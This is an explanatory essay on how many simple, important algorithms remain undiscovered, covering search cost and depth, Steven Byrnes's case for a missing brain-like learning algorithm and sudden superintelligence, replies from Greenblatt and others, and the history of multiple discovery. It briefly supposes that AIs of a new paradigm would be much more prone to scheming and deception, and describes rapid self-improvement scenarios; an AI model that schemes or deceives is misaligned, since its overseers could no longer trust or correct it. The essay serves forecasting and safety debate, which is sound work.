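# Undiscovered algorithms: how many simple, important ideas remain, and whether an AI will find them first

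## What makes an undiscovered idea easy or hard to find

An algorithm is a finite list of exact steps that turns an input into an output, such as long division or the procedure a phone uses to find the shortest route home. Nobody knows how many useful algorithms remain undiscovered. Some may be short and require only what mathematicians and programmers already have. This possibility interests people who study the future of AI because a capable AI could also look for such algorithms, and a better learning algorithm would improve the AI that found it.

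Four properties affect how hard an idea is to find, and people often confuse them: how many other discoveries it needs first, how long it takes to state, how many attempts it takes to find, and whether a nearly correct attempt looks any better than a random guess.

### Learning algorithms and language models

A programmer could try to write rules by hand for telling cats from dogs in photographs. A learning algorithm instead goes through thousands of labelled photographs and adjusts a large set of numbers, called parameters, until the program that uses those numbers labels most of the photographs correctly. The program with its final parameters is the trained model.

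A large language model (LLM) is trained to predict the next token, meaning a word or a piece of a word, from the tokens before it, and it produces text by repeating this prediction. LLMs have billions of parameters and learn from trillions of tokens, according to *Understanding Language Model Mechanisms Through the MicroGPT Framework* (2026). Nearly all use the transformer, a design introduced by Google researchers in 2017, in which the model learns how much weight to give each earlier token when it predicts the next one. Developers then improve the model with post-training techniques, such as refining it for specific tasks (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026).

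Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition, but it usually means a model that can perform any cognitive task a person can, as in the Taipei Times (2026).

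The learning algorithm behind a language model is tiny compared with the model. In *microgpt*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published a single file of 200 lines of plain Python in February 2026 that trains and runs a small language model. "Everything else is just efficiency", he wrote, but efficiency matters a lot, because nobody could train a useful model with those 200 lines in a reasonable time. Willison reports in *nanochat* that Karpathy's complete chat system, with training code and a web page to talk to it, takes around 8,000 lines, and even that would fit in a book.

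### The technology tree

A technology tree shows discoveries as a branching structure in which each one depends on certain earlier ones. The term comes from strategy games. Asterisk's *The Universal Tech Tree* traces it to the 1980 board game *Civilization* and the 1991 video game, in which players unlock new abilities by researching the technologies that lead to them. The article also describes its own factual version, still in progress, which has more than 1,550 technologies, from stone tools to robotaxis, and over 1,700 connections. Strictly speaking, the structure is a directed acyclic graph. Branches can rejoin, because an invention may draw on several earlier ones, but no path leads back to its start.

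The depth of an undiscovered idea is the number of discoveries that people must make one after another, starting from present knowledge, before they can reach it. An idea has depth 0 if people already know everything it needs. Otherwise, its depth is one more than the greatest depth among its missing prerequisites. If several routes lead to the idea, its depth is the smallest number that any of them gives. An undiscovered idea is shallow if its depth is small.

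Ideas can stay at depth 0 for a very long time. Glassblowing is about 2,000 years old, and water clocks, which work on a similar principle to hourglasses, go back at least 3,500 years. Yet the earliest evidence of an hourglass that Asterisk cites is an Italian painting of 1338, a few decades after the first fully mechanical clocks. Perhaps the hourglass had another prerequisite that nobody has thought to include in the tree. A commenter in *Has a technological dependency graph been made?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, says the reasoning behind technology trees can be circular, because historians infer which technologies existed partly from assumptions about what depends on what, and people draw the trees from what historians say existed. Undiscovered ideas are even harder to place in a tree, since their prerequisites may become clear only after someone has discovered the ideas themselves.

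A small invented tree shows how to compute depth. The potters in an imaginary town know how to build a kiln, coat a pot with plain glaze and drive a fire with bellows. They have five more discoveries to make.

| Discovery | What it needs | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Kiln | nothing | known |
| Plain glaze | kiln | known |
| Bellows | nothing | known |
| Blue glaze | kiln, plain glaze | 0 |
| Heatproof glaze | kiln, plain glaze | 0 |
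| Crucible for molten metal | heatproof glaze, bellows | 1 |
| Cast alloy | crucible | 2 |
| Enamelled casting | cast alloy, blue glaze | 3 |

The enamelled casting depends on four earlier discoveries, but its depth is only 3 because only the heatproof glaze, the crucible and the alloy must be found in sequence. One potter can look for the blue glaze while the others work on those three.

Now suppose the potters have 100 minerals on the shelf. One of them turns plain glaze blue, so a potter who tries them one at a time needs about 50 firings on average. The heatproof glaze needs five particular minerals, each in the right one of ten possible amounts. That allows about 7.5 trillion recipes, and at one firing a day a blind search would take about ten billion years on average. Both glazes have depth 0, but they differ in search cost, which is how many candidates a searcher must try before finding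 and recognising the idea, and the resources each trial takes.

### Short answers and long searches

The heatproof recipe consists of five names and five amounts, so its description length, the number of bits or lines it takes to state the idea once somebody knows it, is very small. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) gives the example of a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. Its combination is short enough to write on a scrap of paper, but a burglar trying settings blindly would need about fifty billion billion attempts on average to find it.

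A jet engine is nearly the opposite. Its full description runs to thousands of drawings, and engineers had to wait for efficient compressors and for alloys that stay strong when very hot. But they never had to guess the whole design at once, because they could build the compressor, the combustion chamber and the turbine separately, measure each one and see which fell short.

Simon's safe shows how much it matters whether partial progress is visible. Suppose the lock is defective and each dial clicks when it reaches its correct setting. The burglar can then set the dials one at a time and needs about 500 tries in all. The combination is as long as before and has no more prerequisites, but the burglar can now tell when part of it is right. Similarly, if each right mineral, in the right amount, made the glaze a little tougher by itself, 1,000 test firings, or less than three years' work, would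 be enough for the potters to find all five.

Simon also tells a parable of two watchmakers who build watches of 1,000 parts and are often interrupted by phone calls. One loses all the work on the current watch at every interruption. The other builds in stable groups of ten parts and loses only the unfinished group. If interruptions come once per hundred parts on average, the watchmaker without stable groups takes about four thousand times as long per watch. Simon argues that in problem solving, a partial result that a person can recognise as progress serves the same purpose as a stable group of parts.

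Arthur and Polak (2004), in *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model*, simulated the development of technology with a program that built logic circuits. It started with one simple logic gate and, at each step, randomly wired together between two and twelve existing circuits. It kept a new circuit as a component for later ones if it came closer than other circuits to performing one of a list of useful functions, or did the same job with fewer components. When the list included functions leading up to addition, the program produced a circuit for adding two 8-bit numbers within 64,000 steps. Random wiring alone would have had virtually no chance of finding it, because more than 10^177,554 different functions have the same number of inputs and outputs.

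Then the researchers removed one goal from the list, the "full adder", which adds two bits and a carried bit. The starting gate, the wiring rules and the 2-bit adder stayed the same, but the program did not find even a 2-bit adder in a million steps. The full adder is not a strict prerequisite, because when it was a goal, the program sometimes found the 2-bit adder first, using circuits it had kept for coming close to a full adder. Removing the goal took away this signal of partial progress.

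Arthur and Polak acknowledge that real inventors seldom combine parts at random. They also chose the program's goals by hand, and the program often failed when they gave it arbitrary functions as targets. Simpler circuits helped as stepping stones where complicated circuits repeated their patterns, so the benefit depends on which designs are possible and how well each performs.

### Why short does not mean easy

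Even a short algorithm can be hard to find, because the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. There are 2^L bit strings of length L, so each extra bit doubles the number of candidates, and each extra character of ordinary text, at eight bits, multiplies it by 256. An 80-character line of code is 640 bits long, and about 5 × 10^192 strings have that length.

No realistic amount of computing power could test more than a tiny fraction of that many candidates. Suppose a searcher could test one candidate with each arithmetic operation of a 10^26 FLOP training run. That is about 2^86 tests, enough for every string of ten characters but not every string of eleven. By the February 2025 figures in *Verifiable brute force strength*, all the world's Bitcoin miners together make about 2^94 guesses a year, enough for eleven characters but not twelve. Even if a denser code used two bits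 per character, shrinking the 80-character line to 160 bits, the miners would still need tens of billions of billions of years.

The pseudonymous writer niplav, in *An Exploratory Toy AI Takeoff Model*, pictures the space of all algorithms as an endless binary tree, in which each branch adds a 0 or a 1 and most of the programs are worthless. (niplav no longer much endorses the model built around this picture.) Distance from the root of this tree measures description length, while distance from present knowledge in the potters' technology tree measures depth. An idea can be close in one tree and very far away in the other.

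Testing a candidate can also take far more than one operation. An example is the Busy Beaver game, which the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced in 1962. It is played with Turing machines, idealised computers that follow a small table of rules and write symbols on an endless tape. In one version, the goal is to find the machine of a given size that runs longest on a blank tape before stopping. There are 16,679,880,978,201 machines with five states and two symbols, so 44 bits, less than six characters of text, are enough to identify any one of them. A machine found through a 1983 competition in Dortmund runs for 134,467 steps. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found one that runs for 47,176,870, and a year later Allen Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove it was the winner.

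*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) recounts how an online collaboration proved in 2024 which five-state machine runs longest before stopping. A machine that has not stopped yet may stop later, and no general method can determine whether every machine will stop, so the collaborators had to devise techniques for ruling out whole families of rivals. Their proof covers 181,385,789 machines, 13 of which needed individual proofs. Researchers found the winning machine 27 years after the game began, and proving that it wins took another 35. In February 2026 researchers were still reducing the number of undecided six-state machines, according to bbchallenge's *TMBR* (2026).

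Blind search does badly even when answers are quick to check. *Universal Search* (Fortnow, 2003) explains a method devised by the computer scientist Leonid Levin, using the example of factoring, the task of finding numbers that divide a given number. The method lists all possible programs and gives half the computing time to the first, a quarter to the second, an eighth to the third and so on, until one of them produces a factor. If the fastest factoring program is in place i on the list, the method takes at most 2^i times as long as that program. We therefore already have a factoring algorithm that takes a few sentences to state and is within a constant multiple of the best possible. But for a program in hundredth place that multiple is about 10^30, so the method in this form is useless for factoring.

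This arithmetic applies to searchers with no clues. Karpathy's 200 lines are far beyond the range of any enumeration, yet people found the ideas in them. Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, argues more generally that the forbidding numbers in computer science usually describe worst cases and exact answers, while a practical searcher can accept an approximation, exploit the regularities of typical cases or change the problem. Gwern cites a tour of 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.0474% of the shortest possible, even though finding the shortest tour, known as the travelling salesman problem, is a standard example of a hopeless search. Simon attributes such reductions in search to feedback from what the searcher has already tried and experience with similar problems. An AI will have to get its clues from the same sources to find a short algorithm.

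### The question in three parts

An important shallow idea is one that is within a few discoveries of present knowledge and would make a large difference once found. Neither property implies the other, and people may have already found all the ideas that have both.

People have been slow to find simple ideas before. *What obvious thing are we missing?*, a blog post about whether AI could help with such oversights, gives the bicycle as an example. It needed affordable light metal and rubber, but the knowledge behind its basic design was available centuries before it became popular. Thousands of capable people now work on algorithms, however, and they are most likely to have found the ideas that take little work to search for and give clear signs of progress along the way. What they have missed will tend to be simple ideas that take a lot of work to find, or that lie in areas where few people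 have looked.

An AI might find an idea before people do by making a great many attempts. This helps most when each attempt takes little compute and a computer can check the result, as with a proof or a faster way to multiply matrices. A new learning algorithm may be harder to find this way. If its advantage appears only in large models, each serious test requires a large training run, and a searcher with a million candidates and enough compute for ten such runs needs some other way to choose which ten to test.

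## The argument that a much better learning algorithm is still undiscovered

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks that language models use the wrong kind of learning algorithm and that nobody has yet found the right one. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he calls the missing idea a "simple(ish) core of intelligence". He expects that once somebody finds it, a small group could build superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He expects superintelligence to come from a new paradigm, a family of AI methods with a different basic learning algorithm, but he estimates that more than 95% of the people who work on AI safety and governance expect it to come from steady improvements to language models.

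### The brain as an existence proof

A person can write a business plan, found a company and build it up to a billion dollars a year in revenue, which Byrnes believes language models will never do. AI systems in 2025 could do parts of that job, but people had to assign the parts and keep the project on track. Human brains do the whole job without help from any other kind of mind, so some algorithm can do it. Byrnes concludes that if language models cannot, they are the wrong class of algorithm.

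Byrnes thinks the right algorithm is mainly in the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. The cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers that have their own types of neurons and patterns of connection. Byrnes regards it as more or less one uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings, as an untrained language model does, and learns vision, language, movement and reasoning. Nobody knows how it works, and neuroscientists have published dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers do. According to Byrnes, a correct and complete theory would let a programmer write a simulation with the abilities that the real cortex has when it works with a few other brain regions. Existing simulations are toy models with no practical use. He infers that at least one very powerful learning algorithm is still undiscovered.

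The argument also holds that this algorithm is very general. Little evolution separates people from chimpanzees, and life on the African savannah did not reward skill at farming, computing or building rockets. Yet people invented all of these with one brain design, which about eight billion people now share. Someone who wants to do industrial design can learn it with that same brain. Byrnes expects that AI will likewise learn new jobs without anyone having to adapt it to each one, and he thinks that even people who expect AGI overlook this. Economists tend to assume that people will have to do the adapting, and many AI researchers assume that other AIs will do it. A person learning to operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot gets much better within hours, without a research project, and Byrnes sees no reason why a single AI design could not do the same.

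The brain proves that a learner with these abilities can exist, but it is weaker evidence that the algorithm is unknown. One commenter under *Foom & Doom 1* objects that people might not recognise a familiar algorithm in the cortex if it were there, and cites the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who believes that machine learning has already discovered much of how the cortex works. The commenter adds that several rival designs perform about as well as the transformer and none is much better, which suggests that the gains come mostly from scale. But these rivals are also language models, so they may all share the limitation that Byrnes has in mind.

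Building rockets also took more than the algorithm. People with much the same brains lived for perhaps 300,000 years before anyone built one, and those who did had learned from many earlier generations. A copy of the algorithm with nobody to learn from might take a long time to achieve anything remarkable.

### What the size of the genome shows

Byrnes argues that even readers who doubt his picture of the cortex must accept that the whole brain's algorithm is simple enough to fit in the human genome, which he calls rather small. The genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities and so carries 2 bits, for a total of about 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes.

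An adult brain has about 100 trillion connections between neurons. A list with one bit for each connection would fill 12.5 terabytes, roughly 16,000 times the capacity of the genome, so the genome cannot specify the finished wiring one connection at a time. It can only hold instructions for growing a brain and for changing it with experience. Similarly, Karpathy's 200-line program contains instructions for training a language model but not the values the model learns.

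Taken alone, though, 775 megabytes is a generous limit. At 40 characters a line, it would hold about 19 million lines of code, which few programmers would call simple. Only part of the genome concerns the brain, and only part of that can concern learning, but nobody has a reliable figure for either. A commenter in the thread puts the brain's portion at 1 megabyte, without explaining the estimate. That would be about 25,000 lines, three times as long as Karpathy's complete chat system. Some of the information also lies outside the genome, because DNA needs a living cell to read it, much as Karpathy's file needs a computer with Python installed. The case for a *simple* core therefore depends more on the apparent uniformity of the cortex than on the size of the genome.

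The size of the genome limits how long the algorithm's description can be, but not how hard the algorithm is to find. Even a 1-megabyte description has 8 million bits, and there are 2^8,000,000 strings of that length. Evolution found one that works because it kept changes that helped animals survive and reproduce, which gave it a signal of partial progress. Even with that signal, the search took hundreds of millions of years and an immense number of animals.

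Researchers may find the algorithm with less computation than evolution used, since they can study finished brains and change many things at once. Commenters under *Foom & Doom 1* disagree about how much less. One points out that a training run with about as much computation as a brain performs in a lifetime cost only around $200,000 in 2025. Another asks why the computation needed should be close to one lifetime's and not to all of evolution's. The first replies that both possibilities deserve some weight, and puts the chance of AGI within a decade at around 20% if progress with language models stalls.

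### Earlier versions

The idea is older than language models. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of superintelligence, described a small team whose AI repeatedly improves itself and goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or months. Byrnes traces part of that expectation to Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). On his reading, Yudkowsky thought that human brains are very inefficient and human institutions even more so, so an AI would have plenty of room to outdo people at AI research. Byrnes thinks this emphasis is on too late a stage, because an AI that good at research must already have the general ability he wants to explain, and the most important discovery must already have happened.

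The pseudonymous writer lsusr (2021), in *[Prediction] We are in an Algorithmic Overhang, Part 2*, reached a similar view by elimination. An algorithmic overhang exists when people already have the hardware for a far more capable AI and lack only the algorithm. lsusr considers four possible obstacles to superintelligence: data, hardware, the difficulty of writing the software, and missing theory. lsusr argues that the internet has more data than a person's genes and life experience combined, that more hardware would not bring the algorithms of 2021 up to human level, and that turning a mathematical algorithm into a program is straightforward. That leaves theory, which lsusr considers missing because nobody knows how mammalian brains work.

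lsusr suspects that the core learning algorithm of human beings would fit in a handful of papers about as long and complex as those Einstein published in 1905, but calls this "just gut instinct". If it is wrong, lsusr predicts, nobody will build superintelligence by 2121. Donald Hobson replied under the post that this does not follow. Evolution may have stumbled on a very complicated algorithm for people even though simpler ones would work, and engineers could build one of those instead. Hobson also thought that existing algorithms might be enough if they had far more hardware, perhaps a hundred times the scale of GPT-3, the best-known language model of the time. The brain is one example of a powerful learner, and neither its simplicity nor its complexity settles what other learners are possible.

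### Objections and replies

One objection is that many companies would pay a fortune for a much better learning algorithm, so if one existed, somebody would probably have found it already. Byrnes associates this objection with Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, and refers to Christiano's 2021 debate with Yudkowsky about how suddenly powerful AI would arrive. He concedes that very profitable technologies rarely make a sudden leap that could have come many years earlier, although he knows of a few exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases. He also points to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that still had no proof in 2025 despite a million-dollar prize (a proof came in November 2026, with AI). He says many proofs look elegant afterwards but took a great deal of work to discover.

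This reply explains why the algorithm might still be missing, but not why anyone should expect to find it soon. Byrnes himself says that people have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to work out how the cortex learns, which suggests that the algorithm is hard to find. He estimates that the new paradigm will arrive "probably 5 to 25 years" after 2025, but adds that nobody really knows.

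Another objection is that the algorithm exists, but language models will reach superintelligence before anyone gets it working. Byrnes predicts that language models will not reach superintelligence, "not soon, not ever", even with images and sound, further training on problems that a computer can check, or any other addition. He does not defend this prediction in *Foom & Doom 1*. He admits that he could be wrong and is glad that other people are preparing for that case.

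Byrnes argues that varieties of machine learning can differ enormously, in reply to people who ask why a new paradigm would matter much if it were only another variety. A 2020 paper compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design for processing text, and found that the two improved at different rates as compute increased. Byrnes expects the next change to be far bigger than the one from LSTMs to transformers, and guesses that one gaming graphics card might be enough to train a human-level AI from scratch. He also expects AIs of the new kind to be much more prone to scheming and deception than language models are.

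### The last thirty person-years

Byrnes thinks the hard part will be getting the new paradigm to do anything impressive. He guesses that going from there to superintelligence will take only 0 to 30 person-years of research. By his reading, *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast of how AI might develop, assumes that same step will take millions of person-years.

Byrnes argues mainly from his belief that intelligence has a simple core, which would leave little to add once somebody had it working. He also points to a difference in how language models and brain-like AI would learn. Language models gain most of their abilities by imitating human text, which makes them useful quickly but gives them less to go on as they approach the limits of human knowledge. A brain-like AI would have to work things out for itself. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself.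 He says it took a lot of work to get AlphaZero to the level of a skilled player, and very little more to make it far better than any human. He also cites Nicaraguan Sign Language, which children created although nobody around them used a grammatical language they could copy. He does not think a language model would produce grammar if its training data contained none.

Because language models can already do so much, a new paradigm will attract little attention until it does useful intellectual work that they cannot. Byrnes argues that an AI that can do such work will have overcome every obstacle to superintelligence that he can think of. Its developers can then give it more artificial neurons, run it faster and make many copies that share what they learn. If they get stuck on a detail, they can consult some 100,000 neuroscience papers whose findings will finally make sense. Byrnes says that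 anyone who expects gradual progress should be able to name a bottleneck that would let the AI do impressive things but keep it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work.

He expects this last stretch to take at most two years of calendar time. It might take less than a week if a single training run takes an AI from obscurity past both thresholds.

### Greenblatt's case for a slower change

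Ryan Greenblatt, who also works on AI safety, gave the most detailed answer in the comment thread. Greenblatt doubts that an algorithm with a simple core would be quick to develop. The central ideas behind modern language models would fit into a 30-page guide, but getting from those ideas to the models of 2025 took many years of research. Greenblatt also thinks that the brain is much more complex than a language model's learning algorithm, even counting only the parts of the brain that learn from scratch. Byrnes replied that people easily overestimate the brain's complexity.

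Greenblatt argues that early versions of the new algorithm will work badly and need a great deal of compute. An early version might need 1,000 times the computation of a human lifetime to match the top experts, while already beating them at certain tasks. Companies would run it in the large data centres they built for language models, so a system that automates big parts of AI research would appear more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. On this view, the slow step that Byrnes says he cannot find is making the algorithm more efficient.

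Greenblatt also reads the AlphaZero example differently. He estimates that each tenfold increase in compute raised AlphaZero's play by 2 to 4 standard deviations on the scale of human Go players. Improving from a skilled player (2 standard deviations above the median) to a strongly superhuman one (7.5 above) would then take roughly 30 to 300 times as much compute. For broader work, he expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase when AIs match the best human experts. If that rate held throughout, the same improvement would take nearly 40,000 times as much compute.

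The two also disagree about imitation. Greenblatt expects developers to combine the new algorithm with training on human text, which would make the algorithm useful earlier and the change more gradual. Byrnes thinks imitation would get in the way. In his example, Alice hears Bob say something she does not understand and asks what he means. A reflex to repeat Bob's words in similar situations would not help her learn. Greenblatt answers that people do learn from what others say and write, and that a brain-like AI could probably make better use of such data than people can, because it could see much more of it.

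Another commenter argues that because evolution keeps small changes that help, the brain's algorithm should consist of parts that were each useful when they were added. There might be 20 of them, each hard to discover, and an AI with only the first few might be very expensive to run or no more capable than an unskilled worker. Byrnes replies that an AI with some of the parts missing would do nothing that language models cannot already do, so it would not yet count as impressive. A third commenter supports Byrnes with the example of the steam engine. Engineers developed it through a series of cruder engines that worked, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have a useless machine until the last piece is in place.

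Arthur and Polak's simulated inventor could no longer find even a small adding circuit after the researchers removed one intermediate goal. The search for a better learning algorithm may lack intermediate goals too. Evolution could favor a fish with a slightly better brain, but investors will compare a new learning algorithm with the best language models, and by that standard the early versions may all look equally worthless. If so, Byrnes is right that the final success will come suddenly, but the lack of visible progress will also make the algorithm harder to find.

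During the exchange, Byrnes asked what the improvements to language models since 2019 had consisted of. He later tried to answer this himself in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), where he concludes that the transformer was a big step and that later changes to the core learning algorithm added comparatively little. To him this suggests that people who develop a new method soon get close to the best efficiency their data and hardware allow, which would make a sudden change more likely. But he calls the comparison weak evidence and describes himself as "not remotely an expert" on the subject.

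### What follows for regulation

If Byrnes is right, superintelligence may arrive in a world much like today's, before anyone has sold the new kind of AI or even used it for serious work. People could do the small amount of remaining research, so the AI would not need to improve itself first. He also expects tens of thousands of groups around the world to be able to train such an AI once the method is known, so governments would gain only a little safety by monitoring giant data centres. They would have to control researchers who run small experiments and publish the code online, which Byrnes considers too unlikely to be worth discussing. He wants safety researchers to prepare while the new paradigm still looks irrelevant.

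Even if a much better algorithm exists, the prediction of sudden change depends on the claim that little research will remain after the first impressive result, and the pessimism about regulation depends mostly on the claim that training will take little compute. If the algorithm needed only one more year of work by 30 people, but every serious test required a training run of 10^26 FLOP, progress could still be sudden. However, only a few companies could do the work, and governments would know where to look. If training needed only a gaming graphics card but thousands of person-years of research remained, regulators would have trouble controlling the work, but they would probably see capabilities rise over several years.

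Byrnes presents both quantities as guesses. His compute estimate rests largely on his opinions about which computations the brain performs, and a commenter under *Foom & Doom 1* doubts that it can be right. The commenter argues that the brain has very many long-distance connections, and that a graphics card is fast at arithmetic but poor at moving information among so many points.

### Whether an AI would find it first

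Byrnes also doubts that an AI will find the algorithm, if it exists, before a person does. Many of his critics expect language models to take over AI research and discover any new paradigm along the way. He wrote in 2025 that the models would probably help, but in the way that Google and PyTorch, a popular software library for machine learning, already do. He added that he was not sure he even cared who made the discovery, since he worries mainly about what comes after it.

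Byrnes gives a fuller reason in the discussion under *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, a March 2026 post. He considers a language model whose training data contains nothing about linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices and vectors, or anything that depends on it. He predicts that the model would fail if someone gave it several linear algebra textbooks to read and then asked it to solve problems that go beyond them.

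A human student would come to understand the books over weeks or months because her brain changes as she studies, and each concept she learns helps with the next. The model's parameters stay fixed, and it passes the whole text through a limited number of layers to produce each token. Byrnes argues that these layers are too few to work up from matrices to matrix multiplication to the more advanced concepts that depend on both. The model can write notes to itself, but it has to read them with the same fixed parameters, so Byrnes thinks it would understand them no better than the books.

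A commenter replied that the notes could make a real difference, because the final layers may work out something that the first layers could not, and the first layers can start from there once the model has written it down. Training could also teach the model to write explanations that suit how it reads. The commenter agreed that the models of the time would fail the test, but thought it plausible that larger ones would pass. Nobody had run the experiment when Byrnes proposed it.

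In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*, from mid-2026, Byrnes also argues that language models get their abilities mostly from imitating text. After learning to imitate, a model goes through a form of reinforcement learning (RL), in which it practises on problems whose answers a computer can check, and the training makes successful attempts more likely. Byrnes gives an example with invented numbers, in which imitation raises the chance of solving a task from 1 in 10^100 to 1 in 1,000, and practice raises it from there to 90%. Imitation has then narrowed the search by 322 bits and practice by only 10. Byrnes therefore expects language models to be strongest where they can draw on human concepts.

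Yet a few bits can determine whether a search succeeds. In the comments, Byrnes considers a problem that takes 20 correct steps in a row. A model that gets each step right 10% of the time will solve it about once in 10^20 attempts. If practice raises that to 95%, the model will succeed about 36% of the time. Byrnes would not call this a new kind of reasoning, since the model could already do every step. But it could be enough to find an algorithm that people have missed, if that algorithm is a long combination of familiar steps.

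The comparison with Google and PyTorch is now out of date for mathematics. By the time of Byrnes's mid-2026 post, language models had produced new results on long-standing conjectures, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in the autumn. Byrnes had considered the earlier results. He said that mathematicians who read them learn something new the way one learns a stranger's name, because they can fit the solution into concepts they already have. He contrasted this with the years of study that take a teenager from a first course in number theory to the research frontier. He still held that people can figure things out, especially over long periods, in a way that language models cannot, "not now and not ever".

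The new proofs do not refute this narrower claim, because a model can prove a great theorem without inventing a new body of concepts. But the claim is hard to test, and Byrnes says he finds it tricky to turn into concrete predictions. He is confident only of an extreme one, that language models will never wipe out humanity, invent technology centuries ahead of ours and colonise the galaxy.

Byrnes's critic in the linear algebra discussion thinks that automating AI research may not require such an ability. The commenter writes under *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* that AI research currently offers many easy discoveries that need hardly any new concepts, because statistics, computer science and machine learning have already supplied those concepts. Byrnes is in effect describing a limit on how many new concepts a language model can build on one another. If the missing learning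 algorithm is a new combination of ideas that researchers already have, a language model could find it even if he is right about what such models cannot do. If it first requires several new concepts about the brain, each building on the last, then on his view people will have to develop those concepts themselves. The small size of the genome does not tell us which of these is true, since a short algorithm can take few or many new concepts to discover.

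## Why simple ideas go unnoticed, and how often

The objection that Byrnes associates with Christiano depends on the belief that people find valuable, simple ideas soon after they become available. If that is right, a much better learning algorithm is probably complicated or far in the future. The history of science and technology offers evidence for and against this belief.

### Ideas that several people found

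Alexander Graham Bell filed for a patent on the telephone on 14 February 1876, a few hours before his competitor Elisha Gray. Multiple discovery, in which two or more people independently find the same result, is common. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 cases in 1922, and the sociologist Robert Merton counted 261 in 1961.

*Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (Merton, 1963) describes the usual conclusion that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough people are working on the problem. Merton's own hypothesis, which appears in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, was that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", including those that only one person is known to have made. The chemist Henry Cavendish left many results unpublished when he died, and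 others later rediscovered them. Merton thought that a genius does the work of many less talented scientists, who would eventually have made the same discoveries.

The timing of these cases is better evidence than their number. If an idea had been available for 200 years and nobody had happened to think of it, two people would be unlikely to find it in the same year, let alone on the same day. When they do, something they both needed, such as a new material or a new demand, has probably arrived recently, so the idea has probably not been available for long.

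Brian Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, checked about 190 major inventions from between 1800 and 1970. For 105 of them, he found more than one plausibly independent effort, counting workable descriptions and serious attempts. For 72 of those 105, more than one effort succeeded or came close. Seven men in four countries discovered stainless steel without knowing of one another. Potter often had to judge whether efforts were independent. Thomas Hancock, for example, developed a process for vulcanising rubber only after studying a sample of Charles Goodyear's rubber. The legal scholar Lemley, in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, concludes that nearly all significant technologies have several inventors, and that the exceptions often come from accidents or failed experiments.

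Ordinary discoveries have much less backup. Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, reviews several studies of scientific papers and estimates that about 2 to 3% of results have a simultaneous discoverer. If the chance of someone else finding an abandoned idea were that high each year, the idea would still have a better than even chance of being unpublished after 20 years. But important problems attract more people. Among biologists who work out the shapes of proteins, the most popular group of related proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. With a 10% chance of discovery per year, only about 12% of ideas would still be missing after 20 years. (Statisticians can also use such overlaps to estimate how many discoveries remain.)

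Clancy thinks the ideas most likely to be missed are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards. Potter doubts this is much of a risk, because his list includes some such inventions, like electrical induction, and multiples are still common on it. He calls this weak evidence. A better learning algorithm is a mixed case. Everyone in the field knows it would be valuable, so many people are looking for one, but nobody knows in advance which strange-looking change to a program is the valuable one.

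All of these counts are also limited to ideas that somebody found, so an invention that everyone has missed for 300 years cannot appear on Potter's list. Merton warned that discoveries are inevitable only under conditions that nobody has identified well, because historians know who solved a problem but usually don't know how many people tried and failed.

### Ideas that came late

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, gives Claude Shannon's information theory, published in 1948, as an example of a discovery that nobody else seemed close to making. At about the same time, Norbert Wiener, William Tuller and others published related formulas for how much information a noisy channel can carry. But they did not have Shannon's central theorem, that at any rate below a channel's capacity, some code can make errors as rare as the user likes. Ralph Hartley had proposed a measure of information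 in 1928, and the proof uses mostly older probability theory, so the theorem may have been provable up to 20 years earlier. Nobody knows how long the others working on the problem would have taken to find it.

Scientists sometimes ignore a paper for decades and then cite it heavily. Researchers who study citations call such a paper a "sleeping beauty." A commenter under richard_ngo's *Which scientific discovery was most ahead of its time?* (2019) gives the example of Einstein's 1935 paper with two colleagues on whether quantum mechanics is a complete theory. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, but hardly anyone used them until several botanists reached similar results in 1900. An AI that reads everything might therefore find some important ideas in old papers.

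The flying shuttle is a more convincing example of a missed idea. A shuttle carries the crosswise thread through a loom, and for thousands of years weavers passed it through by hand. In 1733 John Kay patented a device that let the weaver send it across by pulling a cord. In *why did it take so long*, The Roots of Progress cites the historian Anton Howes, who concluded that no technological, economic, legal or social barrier had prevented anyone from inventing it earlier. If Howes is right, a great many weavers missed a simple, valuable improvement to a machine they used every day.

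Byrnes's own example, wheels on suitcases, is weaker than it looks, because the basic idea was around for more than a century but few people wanted it. According to Hagley Museum and Library's *Unpacking the Baggage Behind America's Slow Acceptance of the Wheeled Suitcase* (2024), inventors were putting wheels on trunks in the nineteenth century. They also patented cylindrical trunks that travellers could roll along the ground, but these never seem to have sold. Travellers had porters, and many men thought it manly to carry their own bags. Bernard Sadow's wheeled suitcase of 1972 was top-heavy and hard to turn. In 1991 Robert Plath, an airline pilot, patented a version with the wheels on the short side and a telescoping handle, and it became the standard. Wheels and sliding tubes were old technology by 1972, so the delay in finding the better design was perhaps 19 years.

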